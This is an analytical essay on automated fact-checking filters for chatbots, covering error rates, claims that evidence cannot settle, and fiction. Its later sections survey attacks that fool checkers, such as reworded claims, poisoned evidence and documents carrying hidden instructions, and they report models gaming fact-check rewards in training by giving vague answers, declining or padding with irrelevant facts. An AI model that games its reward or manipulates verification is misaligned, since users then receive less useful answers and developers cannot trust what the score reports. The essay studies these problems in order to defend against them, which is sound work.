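When Amazon released the product widely in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a best case rather than the rate a typical customer should expect. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), a paper by Amazon researchers, gives a more precise figure, reporting soundness above 99% on their benchmarks. High soundness means the system very rarely certifies an invalid answer as valid. The system achieves this partly by translating each statement several times and comparing the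 translations.

Soundness is the right measure for avoiding missed errors, but it doesn't count false blocks, so a perfectly sound system could still fail to certify most correct answers. The proof also begins only after a language model has translated the policy and the conversation, so it can't correct a rule that the model misread if staff missed the mistake. An answer that satisfies every rule can still mislead, and most questions people ask a chatbot have no set of rules to check the answer against.

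### Which uses the figures support

For open-ended conversation, the error rates are a reason to inform people rather than block claims. If a checker is wrong about 950 true claims, attaching warnings would produce 950 bad warnings, which is a real drawback, but a filter would remove all 950 claims, along with the rest of each answer if it blocks whole answers.

Judging harm directly does not clearly avoid these errors. In Zhou and colleagues' test on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SAFESHIELD blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones and allowed 89.5% of the harmless ones. NeMo Guardrails allowed every harmless prompt but blocked only 52.0% of the harmful ones. If 1% of 10,000 real requests were harmful, SAFESHIELD would block 88 harmful requests and about 1,040 harmless ones at the same rates. Harmful requests are probably rarer than false statements in most chatbots, so a harm filter needs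 to be even more reliable on harmless requests than a fact checker does on true statements.

A truth filter makes most sense where an organisation holds an authoritative record, the answers are short and a blocked answer goes to a person who can deal with it. Examples include doses in a hospital's own guidelines, serial numbers in a repair report and entitlements under a company's leave policy. There the checker doesn't have to search a huge collection of documents. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower when the checker had to do that than when it was given selected evidence.

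Checking only the claims that could cause harm if false can also make a truth filter more practical. Suppose an accurate answer about paracetamol contains 20 claims, and the filter passes true claims 98% of the time. If it blocks the answer whenever any claim fails, it will block about a third of such answers. If it checks only the dose against the official leaflet, with the same accuracy, it will block one in fifty. Someone still has to decide which claims are dangerous enough to check, and the filter would miss a falsehood in any of the other 19.

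## Claims that evidence cannot settle

Some claims would stay undecided even with a much better checker, because the evidence doesn't exist yet, can't be obtained, or conflicts.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "House prices will fall next year" | Waiting |
| Value judgement | "Eating meat is wrong" | No evidence alone |
| Vague wording | "Crime is out of control" | A more precise claim |
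| Breaking news | "The bridge collapsed ten minutes ago" | The first reliable reports |
| Private fact | "My landlord has returned my deposit" | The user's bank statement |
| Expert disagreement | "Raising the minimum wage costs jobs" | Better studies, perhaps |
| New finding | "Taking these two drugs together causes falls" | Other researchers repeating the work |

A checker can fail to decide for three reasons, and each calls for a different response. If it found no evidence, it could search again, ask the user for a document, or wait for news reports to appear. If the evidence conflicts, more searching may only turn up more conflicting evidence, so the checker should describe the disagreement. If the sentence isn't a factual claim, there is nothing to search for, and the checker should skip it.

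Common labels blur these differences. "Not enough evidence" covers both facts that nobody has published and facts that the search missed. *AVeriTeC* uses one label for two different problems, conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2020 claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. These figures don't contradict each other, but the phrase "previous years" lets the speaker leave out the rise.

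None of the four AVeriTeC labels is for opinions, because the extractor is supposed to remove them before checking begins. If it misses one, the closest label is "not enough evidence", so a filter that blocks any claim it can't verify would block a sentence like "Lisbon is lovelier than Madrid".

### Whether checkers know when to abstain

The AVeriTeC contests also score systems separately on claims with each correct label, again counting a verdict only if the evidence is good enough.

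| Correct label | Average, 2024 | Winner, 2024 | Average, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Refuted | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Not enough evidence | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Scores from the two years aren't comparable, but in both years systems did far worse on the two undecided labels than on the other two. In 2025 no system scored above 0.1 on either undecided label.

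Part of the reason is that the contest gives teams little incentive to try. Only 59 of the 1,000 test claims in 2025 carried one of these labels, so a team that never used them gave up at most 5.9 percentage points. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* reports that ignoring them was a common strategy in 2024. One team, Papelo, stopped its system from using them because its language model chose them too often. The labels are also hard to learn because they are rare. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes an attempt to train a separate model to spot conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. The attempt failed, which the paper attributes to the shortage of examples, which made up less than 7% of the training data.

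The test is also least likely to include the claims that people find most ambiguous, which are some of the hardest cases. For the 2025 claims, one annotator gathered evidence and chose a verdict, and a second chose a verdict from that evidence alone. If they disagreed, another pair tried. If they disagreed too, the organisers discarded the claim.

A small manual check suggests that systems give definite verdicts when they shouldn't. In 198 cases, members of competing teams and two volunteers read the evidence that a system had retrieved and chose their own verdicts. The system had answered "supported" or "refuted" in 70% of the cases where the reader judged the evidence insufficient, and in 88% of those where the reader judged it conflicting.

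Other models have the opposite fault and answer "not enough information" too often. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested four small and mid-sized models on 300 AVeriTeC claims, giving them the evidence that human annotators had collected and some passages written for other claims. The models recognised between 33 and 42 of the 45 claims that lacked enough evidence. The 27-billion-parameter model recognised 38, but it answered "not enough information" 151 times in all, including for 59 of the 105 claims that the evidence supported. A filter that blocked every claim it could not verify would have blocked all 59.

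One of those claims was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. A nine-billion-parameter model from the same family treated this as a minor gap and accepted the claim. The larger model left the claim undecided, following its instructions more literally. The researchers had developed those instructions with the smaller model and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the result doesn't show that larger models are generally less likely to decide.

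Another run of the test removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages about other claims. The smaller model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because some of the passages were relevant or the models remembered the answer, but others had no good basis. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. In an arrangement where copies of the smaller model proposed quotations as evidence and another copy audited them, the proposers quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365, the auditor accepted it, and the system marked the claim refuted.

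A model that is more willing to say "I don't know" when evidence is missing may also say it more often when the evidence is there. Pavlíček and colleagues found no model that distinguished the two situations well. The four models did even worse on claims with conflicting evidence. The best recognised seven of the 45, and the other three recognised one or none.

### How far professional fact-checkers agree

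If professional fact-checkers often disagreed about a kind of claim, a filter couldn't be blamed for failing to settle it, but its developer would have less reason to trust any verdict on it. Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared ratings by PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Fact checking*, the two had published 1,178 and 325 fact-checks, but they had checked only 77 of the same statements. They gave the same rating to 49 of those and similar ratings to 22.

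How well the fact-checkers agreed depends on the measure. Their ratings were identical or close 92% of the time, but the abstract of Lim's draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Lim considered 0.52 much too low for social science.

Later studies found that most disagreements were about degree. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The ratings were identical for 521, or 69.6%. The researchers read the other 228 and found only one real contradiction. Of the rest, 98 differed because the two organisations had different rating scales, 57 because the claims weren't quite the same, and 59 because the organisations had focused on different things. For example,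 both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly False" instead of "False" because members' office budgets had gone up.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how the *Washington Post* and PolitiFact rated statements that Donald Trump made as president. Only one of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true appeared in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading claims. The two outlets' ratings of how misleading a statement was had a moderate correlation of 0.45, but the *Post*'s ratings of statements that PolitiFact rated "half true" looked random. For example, the *Post* gave its worst rating to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land.

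These results support using professional verdicts to catch plain falsehoods. They help less with a filter's hardest decisions, because a filter that can only block or allow has to draw a line among the half-truths, where professionals agree least. The studies also can't show how fact-checkers would handle most of the claims in the table above, because PolitiFact doesn't check opinions and looks for a verifiable fact before it starts. When fact-checkers do take on broader questions, they may agree less. Lee and colleagues describe earlier research in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

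### The dispute over what agreement proves

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued that much fact-checking rests on a mistaken idea of facts. They objected to giving one rating to a statement that contains several facts, and to rating predictions of events that haven't happened yet. Both practices, they said, assume that facts are unambiguous and that there can be no genuine political debate about them.

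In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied to critics of fact-checking that they had drawn some of their examples from outlets that didn't fact-check regularly or consistently. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent, and argued that fact-checking has an important role as long as politicians continue to engage in unambiguous deception.

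In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) answered Amazeen that agreement among fact-checkers doesn't prove accuracy, since it might come from shared political biases. He also accused Amazeen of ignoring how verifiable facts differ from predictions and from contestable claims about what causes political, social and economic events.

Both sides are partly right. The later agreement studies strengthen Amazeen's case when it comes to outright falsehoods. Markowitz and colleagues also checked ten statements themselves without consulting published fact-checks. All four researchers agreed on eight, and three of the four agreed on the other two. This is modest evidence that professional fact-checkers agree because of the facts, although four academics could also share a bias.

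Uscinski's point about agreement applies more strongly to software, because language models often share the same mistakes. A filter also needs his distinction between kinds of claim, because a checker that treats "Unemployment was 4% in May" and "The new tax caused the unemployment" the same way will present its verdicts on both with equal confidence.

### Three policies on the minimum wage

How minimum wages affect employment is a contestable causal question of this kind. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania didn't. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states and found no sign that the rise had reduced employment. David Neumark and William Wascher later examined payroll records from the same states and concluded that the rise had reduced employment. Economists have argued over the data and methods ever since,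 and the answer may depend on how large the rise is and which workers it affects.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and a checker correctly labels the evidence as conflicting. A filter that fails closed would block both the claim that it does and the claim that it does not. This is even-handed, but it gives the user no help with a question that voters and legislators have to answer. Many political arguments depend on disputed claims about causes, so the policy would prevent the chatbot from discussing the subjects on which people most need to hear the arguments.

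A filter that fails open would release both sentences, however confidently the chatbot states them. A small-business owner might read that a large rise won't eliminate a single job, and a legislator might read that any rise will eliminate thousands. The filter would protect neither of them, although its developer may advertise the chatbot's answers as fact-checked.

Evans and colleagues propose a middle course that allows almost any opinion with suitable caveats. Their rule would block "Raising the minimum wage certainly costs jobs" but permit "A large rise would probably cost some jobs, though economists disagree about how many". The chatbot could also attribute claims to their sources. A checker can confirm the statement "Card and Krueger found no fall in employment", even though the wider question remains open.

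This is the best of the three policies for conversation, because it lets the chatbot discuss the question but still restricts what it can say. It is also the hardest for the checker to apply. Failing closed or open requires only that the checker detect that it can't decide. Under the rule of Evans and colleagues, the checker must work out how much doubt is suitable, which means recognising that the evidence conflicts and judging how strong each side is. The contest results suggest that systems are bad even at recognising conflicting evidence.

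### How much doubt is enough

One simple way to automate the rule is to compare two probabilities:

overstatement = confidence expressed − confidence that the evidence supports

Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a particular minimum-wage rise would reduce employment. If "certainly" expresses 99% confidence, it overstates the evidence by 39 percentage points. If "probably" expresses 70%, it overstates it by 10. A filter that allows 20 points would block the first wording and release the second. But economists dispute the 60%. One who trusts the payroll study might put it at 85%, and one who trusts the restaurant survey at 30%, in which case even "probably" would fail. The rule therefore shifts the disagreement from whether the claim is true to how likely it is. The rule still helps, because a limit below 14 points would block "certainly" under either estimate, but the 20-point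 limit would allow it under the 85% estimate.

A filter has to be selective about which caveats it adds. An answer with a warning attached to every sentence is tiring to read, and people may stop noticing the few warnings that matter. But Full Fact found that chatbots gave misleading answers about British rules because they left out necessary caveats.

Accurate caveats on individual sentences may still leave readers too confident in the conclusion. Suppose a chatbot argues for a policy in five steps and accurately calls each one 80% likely. If the steps are independent and the argument needs all of them, the chance that they all hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Each sentence would satisfy a rule that checks caveats one sentence at a time, but a reader who sees "probably" five times is likely to think the conclusion is probable too.

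A rule about confidence prevents exaggeration, but a skilled persuader can still deliberately mention only the evidence that favours one side. An employers' group could run a chatbot that tells young workers, "Some economists worry that this rise could cost people like you their first job." A union's chatbot could reply that well-known research found no job losses. Both statements are accurate and neither sounds certain, yet they push the listener in opposite directions. The hedge may even help the persuader, because a speaker who admits some doubt can seem more trustworthy.

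Some evidence suggests that toning down uncertain claims works better than withholding answers. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label the steps in their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then drop or soften the unreliable material in the final answer. They scored long answers on both the share and the number of claims that a web search supported. This training raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 65.6 to 70.6. When they instead trained the model to abstain if it was likely to be wrong, its score fell to 30.2, because refusing a whole answer also removes its good claims.

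### Discoveries that no source reports yet

The scoring method of Luo and colleagues counts a claim as good only if a search finds support for it, so a model loses credit for saying something true that nobody has published. Fact-checking in general has this drawback.

Suppose an AI system analyses hospital records and proposes 1,000 new findings about drugs, such as that two particular drugs cause falls when taken together, and 100 of the findings are true. No source mentions any of them, so a checker that works correctly returns "not enough evidence" for all 1,000, which does nothing to separate the true findings from the false ones. A filter that fails open releases them all, while one that fails closed stops the 900 false findings but also loses the 100 true ones, some of which might have prevented injuries. Blocking could still be the better choice if false warnings would lead patients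 to stop taking medicines they need.

An automated checker may reject a discovery because it contradicts accepted opinion. In the early 1980s, when most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall proposed that a bacterium was an important cause. A checker at the time would have found plenty of sources giving the usual explanation and might well have marked the new one "refuted". If so, even a filter that lets through claims the checker cannot settle would have blocked it.

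Blocking could also help entrench a mistaken consensus, the danger Evans and colleagues saw in truth standards. If researchers rely on AI systems to write up results, a finding the filter blocks may never become a published source, so the next checker to search for it will also find nothing.

The rule about confidence would let a system present such a finding as a hypothesis. The system can also make a narrower claim that a checker can test. "Taking these two drugs together causes falls" goes beyond any existing source, but software can check "In these records, patients who took both drugs fell twice as often" by repeating the calculation, just as it can check the steps of a new mathematical proof. It can't confirm from the records alone that the drugs caused the falls, because the patients who took both may have been older or sicker.

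## Deliberate attempts to deceive the checker

The accuracy figures so far mostly come from claims that nobody designed to fool a checker. They are weak evidence of how well a checker will do against an opponent, who can look for a claim or wording on which it fails and then use only that one. A checker that is right 95% of the time on average could be wrong every time about one drug, so it would never stop someone spreading false advice about that drug.

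An opponent can also keep trying. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims, and each new wording of a claim has an independent chance of slipping through. After n wordings,

chance that at least one passes = 1 − 0.9^n

which is 65% after ten wordings and 90% after 22. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026), in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, imagine someone who earns advertising money from sensational posts. The person resubmits the claim that an earthquake was artificial, with small changes, until the checker once returns "true", and then publishes that verdict as an endorsement. This is a scenario rather than an observed case, but inconsistent checkers would make it easier. The small model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested changed 20 of 293 verdicts when they merely repeated the same requests.

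If an unfavorable verdict blocks text, an opponent can also use the checker to block a true claim. When the filter fails closed, the opponent only has to make the evidence look conflicting, and doesn't need a verdict of "refuted".

### Where an opponent can interfere

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 kinds of attack. Of these, 38 change the claim so that the checker searches for the wrong thing or misreads what it finds. Another 13 target the evidence by planting false documents, altering true ones, or making true ones harder to find.

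The remaining two exploit the pairing of claim and evidence. If most claims containing "did not" in a training dataset are false, a model may learn to label any claim with that phrase false and ignore the evidence. Researchers exposed such shortcuts by writing new pairs in which the same phrases appear with the opposite label. Accuracy on these pairs fell by more than 20 points, to below 60%. This method is more useful as a test than as an attack, since a real opponent rarely controls both the claim and the evidence.

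A user who wants a chatbot to state a falsehood has some control over the wording of the claim. An outsider usually can't control the wording, but can publish web pages that the checker may read. Liu and colleagues found defences against only 13 of the 53 attacks. They also found no common benchmark, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

### How far accuracy falls

In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who controls only the claim's wording and knows nothing about the checker's internal workings. They used software to reword 1,642 claims, about half of them true, while trying to preserve the meaning. The accuracy of DEFAME, the checker that SkillCheck's developers used for comparison, fell from 78.7% to 53.7%, little better than guessing. Two other checkers lost about 15 points each. Cruder changes such as misspellings lowered DEFAME's accuracy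 by only six to eight points.

The researchers developed their rewordings against a different system, a version of GPT-4o with web search, so limiting how often someone can query the real checker wouldn't have stopped them. The GPT-4o system's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 57.4%. Some of that drop may reflect small changes in meaning, because the final scoring required only that the new wording not contradict the original, although people reviewed the doubtful cases.

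Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested an opponent who controls some of the evidence. They gave newer models 638 claims with three documents each, and replaced one, two or all three documents with misleading ones. The most damaging replacements were real documents with decisive facts changed. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right label out of six:

| Model and method | No documents altered | One altered | Two altered | All three altered |
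|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, single judgement | 52.7% | 39.2% | 30.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4, single judgement | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4, weighing arguments for each side | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4, assessing evidence in stages | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate on clean evidence when it weighed arguments for each side than when it made a single judgement, but its accuracy also fell far more when one document was altered. Accuracy on clean evidence is therefore a poor guide to robustness. However, many of the model's wrong labels were close to the correct one, such as "mostly false" for "false". With partial credit for these, the score for weighing arguments fell only from 82.5 to 61.4 when one document was altered. A filter that blocks both labels wouldn't be affected by that kind of error.

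Robustness to one attack didn't carry over to others. GPT-5.4 with staged assessment kept almost all its accuracy when one or two documents contained instructions to ignore the other evidence, but its accuracy fell 21 points when a single document contained altered facts.

An opponent may be able to mislead a checker using only accurate documents. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave AI search agents accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by as much as 17.3 points. An accurate page about another painkiller's daily limit might similarly mislead a paracetamol check, and confirming that every source is true wouldn't prevent the error.

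These were all laboratory tests in which the researchers supplied the altered claims or documents themselves. However, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, cite a demonstration that someone could insert content into widely used data collections, including snapshots of Wikipedia, for less than $60.

NPR's test showed that propaganda can already crowd accurate pages out of ordinary search results. A checker that searches the web can find that propaganda too, even if the propagandists were writing for people rather than for checkers.

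### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to compare several sources. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do computer security work, found that this makes an agent more likely to reject a planted claim, because the agent can check the claim against independent evidence. Comparison helps much less if no authoritative source covers the subject, or if the attacker plants the same claim in many places. The sources also need to be independent of each other, so ten pages copied from one press release should count as a single source.

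*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) limits how much any one document can influence an answer. The system first answers the question from each document separately. A small model then tests every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher. If eight pages gave the paracetamol limit as four grams and two planted pages gave it as eight grams, the system would keep the eight accurate pages. If six of the ten pages were planted, it would keep the planted pages.

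The researchers tested this on question answering rather than fact-checking. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents per question, they measured accuracy on questions about current events:

| | No attack | Top-ranked document corrupted | Lowest-ranked document corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the defence** | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| **With the defence** | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The corrupted documents in this test contained hidden instructions, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted falsehoods. The defence lowered accuracy by one point when there was no attack. It needs ten separate answers and up to 45 comparisons before the final answer, which is a lot for a chatbot that has to reply quickly. The researchers prove that planted documents are increasingly unlikely to survive as the number of documents grows, if the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the contradiction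 test rarely fails.

Qazi and colleagues look for passages that don't fit with the rest. Their filter, GLAD, scores each passage as

suspicion = ½ × (distance from the other passages in meaning) + ½ × (distance from them in vocabulary)

and discards the more suspicious half. They planted false passages in the evidence used to train a small checker, and then tested the checker with clean evidence. On a benchmark with six ratings, its F1 score fell from 0.271 to 0.140, and GLAD raised it to 0.236. The share of the loss recovered was

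(0.236 − 0.140) / (0.271 − 0.140) ≈ 73%

With another search model, GLAD recovered 80% of the loss. When there was no attack, it had no measurable effect on accuracy. An older defence, RAGDefender, recovered at most 8% of the loss on the same benchmark, and on another it once left the checker worse off than with no defence. But the attacker in these tests didn't know about GLAD, and Qazi and colleagues expect that one who did could write passages that blend in better. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) also considers current defences insufficient against several ways of manipulating evidence, including what the search retrieves.

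Both of these defences favour claims that most sources agree on, so they could discard the only page that is right. Warren and Marshall's early work on stomach ulcers would have looked like the planted document because it contradicted most other sources.

A checker can judge how reliable each source is instead of counting how many agree, and Schlichtkrull describes software that automatically gathers evidence about a source's credibility. *Poisoned Playbooks* suggests that the strongest practical defence is often to restrict an agent to well-established sources. The agent then misses useful information that appears only elsewhere, and an opponent could still publish reliable material for years before planting a falsehood.

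Archives of earlier fact-checks are harder for outsiders to corrupt, and summaries of PolitiFact's articles greatly improved GPT-4o's accuracy in the test by DeVerna and colleagues. But an archive doesn't cover new claims, and rewording an old claim may prevent a match. The search model that fell to 57.4% in the test by Ou and colleagues had often found published fact-checks of the original claims.

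Breaking a claim into smaller questions can also expose a planted story. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A checker that asks where the story first appeared can trace it to a satirical website, even if someone has planted pages claiming that Connery's friends confirmed it.

*Fact2Fiction* also shows how an opponent can get around this defence by using the checker's published explanations, which reveal the evidence behind a verdict. Access to the explanations raised the attack's success rate by up to 12.4% when the opponent could plant only a few documents. Hiding the explanations would make the checker harder to attack, but readers need them to spot mistakes, so the checker would also be harder to correct. This is a problem for people who would rather inform readers than block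 text.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $4 for a human to verify one long answer. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 answers would cost $40,000, so most developers could afford to review only a selection.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which two people judged 300 claims that an automatic checker, VeriScore, had already labelled. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Human review of rejected claims could therefore prevent many false blocks, but it wouldn't catch a falsehood that an opponent had got the checker to accept. To catch those, reviewers would also have to sample accepted answers, perhaps starting with subjects such as drug doses.

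It is unclear how much human review would make up for the accuracy a checker loses under attack. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have seldom studied whether people notice the attacks that fool software. The two reviewers in the audit agreed on only 78% of the claims, even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

### Models that learn to satisfy the checker

Something similar can happen when nobody intends to deceive the checker. A chatbot that automatically rewrites a blocked answer until one version passes is doing much the same as the person with the earthquake claim.

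Training can teach a model to deceive the checker. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If a fact-checker provides the score, the model learns to produce answers that the checker scores highly, which may not be accurate and useful.

When the score is the share of claims that the evidence supports, saying less is an easy way to score well. An answer with one safe fact gets 100%, while an answer with 45 correct facts out of 50 gets 90%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models learned to avoid errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. The researchers tried rewarding answers that a language-model judge rated more informative, but this didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly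 left developers to choose between concise, accurate answers and detailed ones with a higher risk of invented facts.

A model can also learn to decline. Amatya and colleagues retrained models with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. One of these, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, and the other parts of the reward are left out, answering pays better than declining only when

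2p − (1 − p) > 1

which means when p is above two-thirds. That may be a sensible threshold for questions about drug doses. But a model that knows few of the answers does best by refusing almost everything, and some of the training runs ended that way.

Another way to raise the score is to add true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues at Meta, someone asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The researchers compared several rewards, using VeriScore to check the claims and a language-model judge to compare each answer with the original model's:

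| What training rewarded | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and number of correct facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the best factual scores gave the least helpful answers. Rewarding relevance fixed this, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower than when only accuracy was rewarded. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, also found that a simple penalty for factual errors could be exploited. The model's developers redesigned the score so that redundant claims couldn't distort it, and made the penalty depend on how well the answer did its medical task.

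It is uncertain how much these methods improve accuracy. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the Meta training, the share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, but they used a tenth of the original training steps, so this doesn't refute the larger gain. In a common test on one small model, none of the five methods substantially improved on the model without the extra training. The method with the highest share of supported claims in biographies produced fewer than one claim per answer on average. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered scores by 4 to 15 points for the models that gave long answers.

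Training can also reinforce the checker's mistakes. VeriScore, like the scoring method of Luo and colleagues, gives no credit for true claims that its search can't support, so a model may learn to avoid them. Advice that the checker doesn't recognise as a factual claim isn't penalised, so a model might learn to present doubtful material as advice.

A developer who trains a model on a checker's verdicts shouldn't rely on the same checker as the safety filter. Chen and colleagues ran VeriScore with different models in training and in the final test, but the procedure was essentially the same, and they acknowledge that their model may have learned VeriScore's quirks. A filter that uses different sources and a different method would be more likely to catch what the training checker missed.

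## Fiction, speculation and other harmless falsehoods

A truth filter can also go wrong when nobody is trying to fool the checker and its verdict is correct. If a story's narrator insists that the moon is hollow, the checker can correctly mark the claim as false. That is a poor reason to block the story, because the writer isn't asking anyone to believe the narrator.

### Assertion and pretence

The philosopher John Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared a *New York Times* report with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which an officer called Andrew Chase-White potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary senses, but only the reporter makes an assertion. By Searle's rules, someone who asserts a statement:

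- commits themselves to its truth
- must be able to give evidence or reasons for it
- must not be saying something already obvious to everyone present
- commits themselves to believing it

Murdoch does not follow the rules of assertion in her novel. The novel is not mistaken if Chase-White never existed, whereas a report about President Nixon would be mistaken if Nixon had never existed. Searle concludes that a novelist only pretends to assert things, without intending to deceive, like someone pretending to be Nixon in charades. Unlike a liar, who breaks the rules of assertion, the novelist relies on a shared convention that suspends them.

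An automated fact-check tests whether a statement is true, but not whether anyone asserted it. Searle argues that the writer's intention makes a text fiction, not its wording or grammar, because a novelist can write exactly the same sentence as a reporter. A checker given only the sentence may therefore lack the information it needs to tell whether the sentence is an assertion.

Fiction is only one of several kinds of text in which people write false sentences without vouching for them:

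| Kind of text | A false sentence | What shows that nobody is vouching for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | "The lighthouse keeper had been dead for a century" | The user's request for a story |
| Satire | "Parliament has voted to abolish Mondays" | Its absurdity, or the publication's reputation |
| Role play | "I am the Emperor Napoleon" | The user's instruction to play a part |
| Thought experiment | "The train reaches the speed of light" | The word "suppose", perhaps several sentences earlier |
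| Hypothesis | "An unseen planet is disturbing Mercury's orbit" | A proposal to test the idea |
| Simplified teaching | "Electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun" | The pupil's level, or the words "roughly speaking" |
| Quoted falsehood | "You can see the Great Wall from the Moon" | The words "it's a myth that" |

Most of these signs lie outside the false sentence, so an extractor that splits text into claims can easily lose them. It might turn "It's a myth that you can see the Great Wall from the Moon" into "You can see the Great Wall from the Moon". The checker would correctly refute that claim, and the filter would block an accurate correction. An extractor that restores missing context, as Claimify does, could avoid this if it treated "it's a myth that" or "suppose" as part of the claim.

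Some of these writers are still asserting something. A satirist who invents a vote to abolish Mondays may be sincerely criticising Parliament, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a newspaper article that attacks a political position through relentless irony as non-fiction. A checker would mark the invented vote as false without evaluating the criticism. A teacher who compares electrons to planets asserts the comparison only as an approximation good enough for the lesson. Someone who proposes a hypothesis claims only that it is worth testing, unlike someone who confidently asserts a claim that no evidence can settle.

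### A paragraph of historical fiction

Suppose a user asks for a short story about the Easter Rising, the 1916 rebellion against British rule in Ireland, and the chatbot writes:

> On Easter Monday, rebels seized the General Post Office in Dublin. Nora Keane, who sold stamps there, hid under the counter. Patrick Pearse climbed onto the roof and read out a proclamation of independence. "The German army has landed in Kerry," a rebel told Nora. By Friday the British had surrendered.

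An accurate checker that took the claims one at a time would return these verdicts:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels seized the post office | Supported | They did so on 24 April 1916 |
| Nora Keane hid under the counter | Not enough evidence | She is an invented character |
| Pearse read the proclamation from the roof | Refuted | He read it outside, in front of the building |
| The German army had landed in Kerry | Refuted | No German troops landed in Ireland |
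| The British had surrendered by Friday | Refuted | The rebels surrendered on Saturday |

A filter that removed only the refuted sentences would cut the story's ending and leave Nora under the counter. A filter that failed closed, removing every sentence it couldn't verify, would also cut the sentences about Nora and leave only the one that could have come from a history book.

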